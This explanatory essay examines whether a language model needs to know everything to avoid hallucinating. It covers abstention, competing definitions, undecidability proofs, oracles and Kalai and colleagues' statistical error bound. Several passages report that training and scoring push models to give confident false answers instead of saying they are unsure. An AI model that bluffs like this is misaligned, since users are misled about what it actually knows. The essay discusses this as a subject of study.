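# Whether a language model must know everything in order never to hallucinate

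## Hallucination, omniscience and abstention

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first produce a base model by training it only to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which is how ChatGPT and Claude were made. Nothing in the first stage labels sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling errors disappear with enough training text because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other text.

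When a language model doesn't know a fact, it often produces a plausible substitute. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a definite but false answer, given as if it were true, a hallucination.

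People disagree about whether anyone could build a language model that never hallucinates. Some hold that such a model would have to know everything. Others reply that a model with limited knowledge can avoid false answers by outputting "I don't know".

### Three outcomes of a question

A model asked a question with one correct answer will answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain. An abstention is an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, and is neither correct nor incorrect.

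Many tests report only the share of right answers, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI reported results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, and the newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

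Real replies do not always fit this three-way division neatly. "Sometime in autumn" is a true answer to the birthday question, but less specific than a date. "I would guess 30 September" falls between an answer and an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call the division "deliberately simple" for this reason in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of their work, published in *Nature*. The division is enough for the argument about omniscience, which concerns definite answers.

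### The argument in premises

Written out, the case for omniscience runs as follows.

1. A model that never hallucinates never gives a false answer.
2. People can ask it anything.
3. It must give a definite answer to whatever they ask.
4. So it must know the answer to every question.

If the first three lines are true, the model gives a true answer to every question. Calling this "knowing everything" is slightly loose, since a program could in principle be right by luck each time, but nobody would rely on that. Training on a wide range of text would not be enough, because some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have correct answers that appear in no text. A model that must answer every question would therefore need knowledge beyond anything its developers could collect.

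The argument's conclusion therefore follows if its premises hold. The first is true by definition, and the second describes fairly well how people use a general chatbot. The third, that the system must always answer, is a demand someone makes of the system, and a designer can decline to meet it.

A program could store the capitals of ten countries and answer "I don't know" to every other question. It would return "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, and "I don't know" when asked for the capital of an eleventh country, tomorrow's weather or a proof of a theorem. People could ask it anything and it would never give a false answer, though it knows only ten capitals. Without the requirement to answer every question, then, the first two premises hold and the conclusion is false.

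*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that a model can avoid hallucinating without knowing everything. Its example is a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator, which answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8" and returns "I don't know" to everything else. In the limiting case, a model abstains on every question and so never hallucinates. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, gives this case in a talk of the same title as the reason why no theorem could show that every language model hallucinates.

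One could also block the argument at its second line by building a form that accepts only questions about those ten countries. The effect is the same, except that the form restricts what a person can ask.

A defender of the argument may object that a program which refuses nearly everything is hardly a language model. Kalai and colleagues concede part of this, saying that a model that always abstains fails to match the range of text people write, which is the basic job of modelling language. This is a serious objection about usefulness, but it does not support the conclusion that avoiding falsehood takes complete knowledge.

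### Knowing every truth and never being wrong

The argument that a language model must know everything in order never to hallucinate leaves out the distinction between knowing every truth and believing no falsehoods. Philosophers drew that distinction to describe God, long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* starts from a standard definition, on which a being S is omniscient if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. Some philosophers add that S must believe no falsehoods. The encyclopedia treats this addition as redundant on modest assumptions, since for every false proposition, S already knows the true proposition that it is false.

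An infallible being is one that could not be mistaken. It need not be omniscient, because a being that could not believe a falsehood "might nevertheless fail to believe all truths", in the encyclopedia's words. An omniscient being need not be infallible either, because it might know every truth and still have been capable of error. Essential omniscience, which means being omniscient and unable to be otherwise, does guarantee infallibility.

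A language model's infallibility depends on what it outputs, whether or not it has beliefs. A model is infallible if it never asserts anything false, however little it asserts, so the ten-capitals program is infallible. A person who knows the truth can still state a falsehood, by lying or by a slip of the tongue, and a model could likewise hold the right information and output something else. Omniscience is therefore not needed to avoid false assertions, and it would not be enough without some guarantee that the model's output follows its knowledge.

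Let Q be the set of all questions that have a correct answer, t(q) the correct answer to question q, and A(q) the system's response, which may be an abstention. The system's coverage is the set C of questions on which it does not abstain. The system is sound if A(q) = t(q) for every q in C. Soundness does not depend on the size of C, which is ten for the capitals program and zero for the model that always abstains, which is trivially sound. Soundness requires a correct answer to every question in Q only under forced answering, the separate condition that C = Q.

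A model can abstain often and still be unsound. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave a definite answer to 48% of the SimpleQA questions and was wrong on 26% of all questions, so more than half of its answers were false. About three quarters of o4-mini's answers were false. The newer model answered about half as many questions but was still far from sound, because it should have abstained on many of those it answered. The capitals program avoids this problem only because its programmer hand-coded the boundary of C.

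### Where an oracle might be needed

In computer science, an oracle is a source that correctly answers every question of a specified kind. An all-knowing oracle correctly answers every question of any kind. People who say that a model would need an oracle to never hallucinate may be referring to any of three places where one might be used, each with different requirements for the oracle.

The oracle may be part of the model that answers. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Shi and colleagues explicitly claim that a standalone model must hallucinate but a model joined to an oracle need not. In their proof of the second claim, the model passes each question to the oracle and repeats the reply. The model is never wrong because the proof defines the truth as whatever the oracle returns. They offer this as a theory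 of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on fetched documents to answer. Document search is a poor match for the proof's oracle, because documents can contain corrupted data and the oracle cannot. In their own experiments, retrieval reached about 98.6% accuracy and scored 76.5% on a test of robustness to 15% corrupted data.

It may sit instead in the source from which the model learns. If the programmer of the capitals program copied the ten names from an almanac with a misprint, the program will return the misprint for ever. Kalai and colleagues list the same problem for language models under the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out": large collections of training text contain many factual errors, and base models may reproduce them. (Clean data would not settle the matter, for statistical reasons that need a discussion of their own.)

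The last place is the judge who marks the answers, since somebody has to hold the ground truth, the correct answers to compare with the model's. Kalai and colleagues point out that several prominent tests use another language model as the judge, so a confident bluff may pass as correct. A judge can also take part in training. They describe a 2018 method by Hanneke and colleagues in which the learning algorithm submits candidate outputs to a "validity oracle", such as a human, and learns from the verdicts.

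None of these oracles has to know everything to serve the capitals program. The program needs ten entries, the almanac has to be right about ten countries, and a judge with ten correct answers can mark every definite answer the program will ever give. The knowledge required grows with the number of questions the program answers, not the number that people might ask. Judging a language model is much harder because nobody has a list of the questions it will answer.

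### What counts as a hallucination

So far, "hallucination" has meant a false answer given as true. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) reported that not everyone accepts this definition, and the disagreement directly affects the question of omniscience. The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues avoids what it calls "definitional tangles" by analysing an abstract set of errors, but for this question it is better to examine the competing definitions.

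The table shows which of three test cases are hallucinations on each definition. In the first, the capitals program returns "I don't know". In the second, it returns "Sydney" for Australia because its almanac, which is normally reliable, has a misprint. In the third, a different machine that stores nothing about Mongolia picks a city name at random and happens to return "Ulaanbaatar".

| A hallucination is … | "I don't know" | False answer from a normally reliable source | True answer by luck |
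|---|---|---|---|
| a false answer given as true | No | Yes | No |
| a departure from a supplied source | No | No, if that is the supplied source | Yes, if the source lacks it |
| an answer without support | No | No | Yes |
| an inaccurate model of the world made visible | No | Depends on the reference world | No |
| any output of a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| any mismatch with the one correct output | Yes, as a rule | Yes | No |

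The oldest of these definitions is based on the source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document does not support, even a true one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, when the original article says it approved it. Specialists call such a contradiction intrinsic. They use the term for the other kind, extrinsic, less consistently. Some apply it to anything that the source cannot confirm, and others to a conflict with the training data or with reality.

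If hallucination means stating something that the supplied document does not support, a model does not need to know everything to avoid it. A program that copies the document word for word never hallucinates, whereas an all-knowing summariser would hallucinate if it added a true fact from elsewhere.

A related definition counts output as a hallucination if it has no grounding in the training data or the prompt, rather than in a supplied document alone. Kalai and colleagues mention it as a common alternative to their own. The theory of knowledge has a similar requirement. On the traditional analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The random "Ulaanbaatar" is true but unjustified, so someone who wants models to give only answers they have grounds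 for will want to count it as a hallucination.

The source supports the misprinted "Sydney", so it does not count as a hallucination under the support definition. Kalai and colleagues can treat the two definitions together because their mathematics assumes error-free training data, which cannot support a false statement. Real data contain errors, so a model that never hallucinates under the support definition could still be wrong as often as its sources are.

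Liu and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, try to cover these senses with one definition. They define hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world that becomes visible to the user, and they ask anyone who uses the word to specify three things first. The reference world is the structure that determines what is true, such as a document, a database or the position on a chessboard. The view is the part of that world the model has access to. The conflict policy is a rule for which source prevails when sources disagree. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

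Whether a reply counts as a hallucination can depend on which reference world is specified. In one paper's opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

An abstention contains no false claim about the reference world, and Liu and colleagues accept that a model with a poor picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. They add that abstaining solves no other problem. A program that operates web pages and has missed the "Submit" button may correctly report that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still hasn't submitted the form.

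Liu and colleagues recommend that the reference world for open questions be bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. If the reference world is the almanac with the misprint, "Sydney" counts as true. The judge then doesn't need to know everything, but can conclude only that the model agrees with the almanac. Some invented details also won't be marked false. In one of their examples, a model says the fictional country of Freedonia has a population of two million, and the claim is only "unknown" because no document confirms or denies it.

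The proposal also has some internal tension. Liu and colleagues want to separate a wrong picture of the world from an error of incentives, where training has led a model to answer confidently despite its uncertainty. But their formal test checks only the output, so a false bluff and an honest mistake fail it in the same way.

Some commentators hold that everything a language model produces is hallucination, and that some of it happens to be true. The technology columnist Cringely's argument supports this view. He argues that a fake citation resembles the thousands of real ones in the training text, and that the model has no basis for selecting the real one, because truth is a relation between a sentence and the world and the model was trained only on sentences. Abbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, a reply to OpenAI's post of that title, similarly objects that developers train these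 models to produce fluent language, and that nobody should expect them to tell valid statements from invalid ones.

This is a fair description of the first stage of training, but as a definition it makes the question trivial. A model produces "I don't know" by the same process as any other sentence, so that would count as a hallucination too, as would every answer from an omniscient model. Only a model that produced no output would never hallucinate. The definition also ignores differences in accuracy, which users care about. Although GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini work by the same general method, o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. Cringely's claim that the machine cannot prefer the real citation is an empirical one, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity carries some information about whether an answer is correct.

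### Inevitable or avoidable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no computable language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They work in a formal world where each input string s has exactly one correct output, f(s). A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from f(s). Abstaining therefore counts as a wrong output, unless "I don't know" happens to be the correct one. The definition, and therefore the proof, assumes that the model must answer. Wang and colleagues make the same choice more openly. They write that when a model cannot answer a question correctly, silence or refusal "is a failure to complete the task".

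By contrast, OpenAI argues in a post that hallucinations are not inevitable, since language models can abstain when uncertain. This is a claim about what is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that its own models still hallucinate.

The two positions are logically compatible. Xu and colleagues show that a system which must match the correct output on every input will fail on at least one, while OpenAI describes a system that need not match every output. The positions conflict when Xu and colleagues apply their result to real language models, on the ground that the formal world is part of the real one. They write that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", so the conflict depends largely on whether a general problem solver may decline a problem.

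## Why no program can answer every question correctly

Any program that has to answer every question will get some wrong, however much data its developers collect. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s for yes-or-no questions in mathematics, and arguments that language models must hallucinate still use their method.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts from one to ten, and others run for ever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. One example tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false.

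The halting problem is to write one program that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and correctly answers whether that program would eventually stop. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

No program can answer every question correctly, and the proof is short. Suppose a program H always answers yes or no to the question "Does program P stop on input x?" A programmer can then use H to write another program, D, which works as follows.

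1. D takes the text of a program P as its input.
2. D asks H whether P stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H replies yes, D runs for ever. If H replies no, D stops.

When D runs on its own text, H's answer about it is wrong either way. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops.

The programmer could repair H by adding the correct answer about D to a table of exceptions. But the repaired H is a new program, and the same method produces a new D that it gets wrong. Any program that must reply yes or no to every halting question is wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into a perfect program, which the proof rules out.

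The proof doesn't depend on how H works inside, so it also applies to language models. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives the general form. Let A be a set of numbers for which no program can decide membership. Then any program that must reply yes or no to "Is x in A?" gives a wrong answer for some x. The paper presents this as a standard fact, and it is the firmest version of the claim that a model forced to answer must hallucinate.

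No single program can answer every halting question correctly. Each individual question still has a correct answer, and either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will give it.

A program can also answer every question correctly in many infinite families of questions. Imamura gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, for which a procedure settles every statement. A program that follows it could answer infinitely many questions without error, even if it had to answer every one, and without having any information about birthdays or capitals. However, Xu and colleagues point out that the procedure's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so a language model running at ordinary speed would fail on long ones.

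### A truth built to contradict every model

A defender of language models could object that few people ask halting questions, so Xu and colleagues argue more broadly that a model of any design fails as a general problem solver. Their formal world assigns exactly one correct output to each input, and any mismatch counts as an error.

The training conditions are generous, since the model trains on a stream of correct question-and-answer pairs for as long as its developers like. The only requirement is that the model is a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns some output.

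The proof starts by listing every model many times, once for each amount of training it might have received: the first model untrained, the second model untrained, the first model after one example, and so on. The proof still applies to a model trained on more data, because that version is already on the list. The questions can also be listed, because every question is a finite string of characters.

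We then choose a correct answer to question i that none of models 1 to i gave. The table shows this for three models and four questions, with numbers as answers. Each correct answer is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that none of the models considered for that question gave. From question 3 onwards, all three models are considered.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
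|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Declared truth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

On question 1, the truth has to differ only from model 1's answer, so it is 1, and models 2 and 3 happen to be right. On question 2, it has to differ from the answers of models 1 and 2, and only model 3 is right. Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 on every question from the second, and model 3 on every question from the third. In an endless list of models, model k is likewise wrong on question k and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

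This version needs many possible answers, because if only yes and no are available, two models that disagree can't both be wrong. The argument can be adapted to yes-or-no questions by listing each model infinitely often and matching each question to one entry on the list. The correct answer to each question then need differ only from the answer given by the model at that entry. Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation because, in its simplest form, the correct answers differ from the entries along the diagonal of the table. The program D in the halting proof uses the same method when it does the opposite of whatever H predicts.

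Xu and colleagues apply the construction both to all current language models together and to individual models. All current language models run in polynomial time, which means their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all programs of that kind, so the construction gives one set of correct answers that every current model fails to match. For any other computable model, taken alone, the list needs only the versions of that model from each stage of its training.

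### What the theorem shows about real models

Suppose question 3 in the table were "What is the capital of Australia?" and all three models answered "Canberra". The construction would then count some other answer as correct, because it chooses each correct answer from the models' outputs, regardless of what the question means. The theorem establishes that for every list of models there is some assignment of correct answers on which they all fail. It does not establish whether they all fail on the real assignment, in which the capital is Canberra.

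The declared truth is also computable. A program can work it out by running the first i models on question i and applying the rule. That program would be right about everything in that world, but it isn't on the list. So for each model, the theorem provides a world in which that model errs, and for each of those worlds there is a program that never errs in it. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any family of computable truths that a program can list, there is a model that learns any member of the family perfectly from a finite number of examples.

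The halting problem doesn't have this weakness, because whether a given program stops is a fact that nobody invented to make H fail. Xu and colleagues need such facts to extend their result from their formal world to the real one, so they list real problems that are impossible or very slow to compute, including some in logic.

Xu and colleagues' experiments support this less than they suggest. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models, including GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. All five failed at length seven, where the full answer is 128 strings. The list doubles with each extra letter, so a polynomial-time program will eventually be unable to complete it, but 128 strings is far too few for that to explain the failures. A few lines of code would have produced the list, but the prompt told the models not to respond with a script.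 The same models also failed to return the fifth character of 256-character strings, a task that Xu and colleagues class as learnable, so something other than computability was causing failures.

The theorem does not establish how often a model will be wrong. A model that is wrong on infinitely many questions might be wrong on nearly all the questions people ask, or on none of them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities and leave the risk of hallucination on real problems as an open question.

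They treat "I don't know" differently in different parts of the paper. The formal definition normally counts it as an error. In a side note, they restrict the practical conclusion to "useful" models, which may refuse any number of questions but must eventually answer one from outside their training data. They write, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." In one of their experiments, on the ordering of coded numbers, a model that replied "unknown" to every statement about unfamiliar strings would have counted as successful.

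The side note also claims that a model which answers some unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world". This is true but very weak. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' example returns 11 for "3+8" without having stored that sum. There is a formal world in which the correct output is 12, and the calculator hallucinates there, but nobody would count this as a fault. A model with reliable information about which world it is in can rule such worlds out. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

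Later writers often drop these conditions. Cossio takes the theorem to confirm that current and future models will always hallucinate to some degree. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) comes closer to the argument from omniscience. It attributes hallucination in very general settings to the fact that models "cannot know everything", though it adds that a failure becomes a hallucination when the model still produces an answer. Its example is a model that guesses at a rare fact missing from its training data, but the diagonal proof would hold even if the data had no gaps.

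### Undecidable or negligible

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) makes the strongest claim in this literature. It argues that every stage of a language model's work has some probability of hallucination that no improvement in design or data could reduce to zero. These stages are compiling the training data, finding the right fact, interpreting the request, writing the reply and checking it.

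In their argument about training data, Banerjee and colleagues imagine a model that outputs a sentence saying that some true facts are missing from its training data. They count this as a hallucination whether the sentence is false or true, because if it is true, the data can't verify it. The argument assumes that the model outputs the sentence and that a true statement counts as a hallucination when the data don't support it. If only false answers count as hallucinations, a model with a finite training set doesn't hallucinate by outputting this sentence, because the sentence is true.

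For the later stages they rely on undecidability, which means that no program can correctly answer every question of a certain kind. To show that finding a fact in a large body of data is undecidable, they treat the model as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, and let the body of data grow without limit. They then ask whether an arbitrary machine accepts the correct string and no other. They argue that a program that could always settle this could also settle whether an arbitrary machine accepts a given string, which is known to be undecidable.

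The step as written has a gap, since a machine might accept other strings besides the given one, and the test would then return the wrong verdict. The gap is easy to close by first altering the machine to reject every other string. The larger difficulty is that the result shows that no checker can judge every possible machine, but not that each particular machine has some chance of failing. The ten-capitals program, for example, retrieves its ten facts without error every time.

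Their claim that a model can't predict where its own output will end, and so might produce any sequence of words, has a similar problem. Developers can cap the length of a reply. According to Xu and colleagues, generation in practice stops after a fixed number of steps or at a special stopping symbol.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply to both papers. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. That truth can't be computable, because the program computing it would then be a model that never errs on it. They object that counting errors is the wrong measure, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability.

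Suppose a user asks question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that answers the first ten questions correctly and all the rest incorrectly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks one of them is 1/1,024.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that developers can push the probability of hallucination as low as they like, whatever the truth is and however the questions are distributed. They have to set two tolerances, one for the error rate and one for the chance of an unlucky training set, and then collect enough data. The proof makes these assumptions:

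- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- There is enough data, and to know in advance how much is enough, developers need some information about how long questions tend to be.

The proof uses a deliberately crude program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer. It returns the stored answer to any question it has stored, and an empty string to any other. With enough training data, it will have stored almost every question that is likely to come up.

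The amount of data needed can be enormous. Suzuki and colleagues give the example input "What is language?", which is 17 characters long. Even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^24 strings of that length. They also prove that the data needed grows exponentially with input length for any method that doesn't exploit some regularity of real language. They say explicitly that practical models don't need so much data, since the theorem is meant to rebut the diagonal argument, not to guide the design of models.

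I think the rebuttal succeeds against the claim that computability explains the errors people meet in practice, but it doesn't show that a model can avoid hallucination entirely. Banerjee and colleagues' claim that the probability of hallucination is above zero is compatible with Suzuki and colleagues' claim that it can be made as close to zero as one likes. Suzuki and colleagues say that whether a negligible probability is acceptable depends on the application, and they cite information theory, where engineers accept compression schemes that fail on very rare messages. Their guarantee also covers only questions from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't apply when a user looks for questions that the model gets wrong.

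If an empty string counts as an abstention, Rote Memorizer never gives a false answer, even after a single training example, because every answer it has stored is acceptable under the first assumption. More data only increases the number of questions it can answer. Suzuki and colleagues count the empty strings as hallucinations because, like Xu and colleagues, they require an acceptable output for every input. The program still depends on a limited oracle, because whoever supplied the training answers had to be right, but only about those questions.

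### Whether an oracle would help

In 1939, Turing introduced the oracle machine, an ordinary machine that can consult an outside source, the oracle, for correct answers to problems that no machine can solve, such as the halting problem. He wrote nothing about the oracle's nature except that "it cannot be a machine", as Calculemus' *Alan Turing* quotes him.

A universal system is one that can imitate others. Wolfram Science's *Oracles* explains that a halting oracle for one universal system could answer halting questions about every system that the universal system imitates, once someone had translated the input. A language model connected to such an oracle could answer every halting question about ordinary programs, and could settle Goldbach's conjecture by asking whether a program that searches for a counterexample stops.

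But programs that consult the oracle may also stop or run forever. Suppose one of them, H*, could always correctly determine whether an oracle-consulting program stops. A programmer could then write D*, which runs H* on D*'s own code and does the opposite of what H* predicts, so H* would be wrong about D* just as H was wrong about D. The oracle can't resolve this because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and D* consults the oracle. A stronger oracle could handle D*, but programs that consult that oracle would have their own halting problem, and so on without end. Imamura's main theorem, which concerns programs that may abstain, also holds at every level of this hierarchy.

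Even an all-knowing oracle can be made to give a wrong answer if it must reply yes or no. Suppose someone asks it, "Will you answer no to this question?" A reply of "yes" is false because the oracle did not answer no, and a reply of "no" is false because it did.

More knowledge would not help the oracle, because even if it knows which word it is about to say, that word will still be wrong. The question is meaningful, though "This sentence is false" may not be. It asks about a future event, and a bystander who knew what the oracle was going to do could answer it correctly. But the correct answer depends on the oracle's own reply, whereas Xu and colleagues assume a truth that is fixed before the model responds.

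The oracle can avoid asserting a falsehood if it is allowed to decline. If it replies "I'd rather not say", the correct answer to the question is "no", because the oracle didn't answer "no", and anyone else can correctly say so. An omniscient being that must answer can therefore be made to assert a falsehood, but the ten-capitals program can't be, because it would return "I don't know".

### Whether there is such a thing as every truth

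The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued, also by diagonalization, that the idea of an all-knowing oracle fails at an earlier point, because there is no set of all truths for it to know.

Suppose there were a set T containing every truth. For any collection S of truths from T, there is a truth specifically about S, such as the truth about whether S includes the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Different collections have different truths about them, so we can pair each collection S with its own truth, τ(S). Let R be the collection of all these truths that don't belong to the collection they are about. By this definition, R's own truth, τ(R), belongs to R if and only if it doesn't belong to R. This is a contradiction, so T cannot exist.

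Georg Cantor had used this reasoning to prove that any set has more subsets than members. Grim added that there is a separate truth for every subset of the truths, so no set is large enough to contain them all. If omniscience means knowing everything in the set of all truths, nothing could be omniscient.

Alvin Plantinga, replying to Grim, denied that omniscience requires such a set. The standard definition covers every proposition without collecting them into a set, much as mathematicians talk about every set although standard set theory has no set of all sets. Grim answered that the argument can be restated without sets and still produces the contradiction. The dispute then depends on whether "every proposition" has a definite meaning when the propositions form no set, which philosophers haven't settled.

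Grim's argument matters less for a system that answers typed questions, because it leaves room for an answer key to those questions. Every question a user can type is a finite string, and the finite strings form a set whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The truths that cause Grim's contradiction outnumber the strings, so most of those truths correspond to no question that anyone could type.

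## Why training leaves gaps in what a model knows

Most false answers from language models concern ordinary facts that someone could look up, such as dates, names and book titles. The halting problem is irrelevant to these errors. A statistical explanation fits better, starting from the limits on what a base model can learn from a finite amount of text, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Facts with a pattern and facts without one

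A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it could train on every birthday in the world except one and still have no information about that one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call facts like birthdays arbitrary and facts that follow from a rule systematic. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair. What someone ate for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but it is systematic if the person eats the same lunch every day.

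"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses sentences about lunch to show how good prediction can produce false statements. Many people write about having a tuna sandwich at some restaurant, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. A program that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences will describe many lunches that never happened. A base model uses the same probabilities to predict text and to write it, and its training rewards only the prediction.

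### Using a language model to classify texts

In their *Nature* article and its 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about error rates. Three of the four worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint, and the fourth, Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

A model makes no errors if it always abstains or if it always repeats a random document from error-free training data. Neither kind of model matches the probabilities of the text people write, so the theorem includes a term for how closely a model matches those probabilities.

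The theorem concerns a set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E, with sizes |V| and |E|. All the training data are valid, and "I don't know" counts as valid too. A language model gives each text a probability of being generated.

Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test in which a classifier has to tell valid texts from errors. On half of the trials, the examiner draws a text from the source of the training data, so the text is valid. On the other half, the examiner picks one of the errors at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a text as valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

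err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that it generates an error.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate, the probability that the classifier gives the wrong verdict on a trial. The letters stand for "is it valid".
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong about a fact than to be right.
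- δ is the gap between how often the model generates texts that the classifier accepts and how often the source of the training data produces those same texts.

Suppose a model has no information about a stranger's birthday, and the only plausible texts are the 365 statements that give one date each. One is valid and 364 are errors. The model gives each a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the valid statement, which makes its misclassification rate 1/2. Since no text is above the threshold, δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

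The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, but the examiner presents it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because errors come up in half of the trials. So each such error adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

The classifier can also reject a valid text. Suppose it rejects 30% of what the source produces. The examiner draws from the source half of the time, so these rejections add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, the model also generates rejected texts 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are only |V| valid texts and each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model. Rejected valid texts therefore make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and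 the rest of the 30% must be errors.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version for models that respond to prompts. It has the same form but compares the largest number of valid responses to any prompt with the smallest number of erroneous ones.

### Why a base model has a small δ

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration. Calibration normally means that stated confidence matches how often the statement is right, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. δ is a weaker measure and concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, whether or not it states its confidence to the user.

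Training a base model lowers its cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives real text a low probability. If a model generates the texts above the threshold too often, its developers could lower its cross-entropy by reducing the probabilities of all those texts by the same small factor and increasing the others to compensate. Successful training should already have made such a simple improvement, if the model is flexible enough, so δ should end up close to zero.

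A small δ doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero but has learned nothing. For the theorem, all that matters is that ordinary training lowers δ, because a model with a small δ and a high misclassification rate must generate errors.

### From rare facts to a minimum error rate

A classifier can do no better than chance on a birthday that the training data never mention. Suppose it accepts one date in ten for that person. It then accepts about a tenth of the wrong dates and rejects the true date with probability nine tenths, since any date is equally likely to be the true one. Half of the trials show a wrong date and half show the true one, so the misclassification rate averages 1/2. The same is true if it accepts half of the dates, or none. Apart from the correction terms, a calibrated model's error rate is at least twice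 this rate, or 1, so the model is wrong whenever it gives a date for such a person.

Training data cannot list the people it leaves out, but it is still possible to estimate how often questions about them will come up. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be something new, called the "missing mass", is roughly the share of observations so far that were of things seen exactly once.

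For example, a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. Turing's estimate is a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught before. Any of the 100 could have been the last one she caught, and if it had been one of those 20, its species would have been new to her.

Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate of training data as the number of questions the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. This can differ greatly from the share of people who appear only once. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different stranger's, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once.

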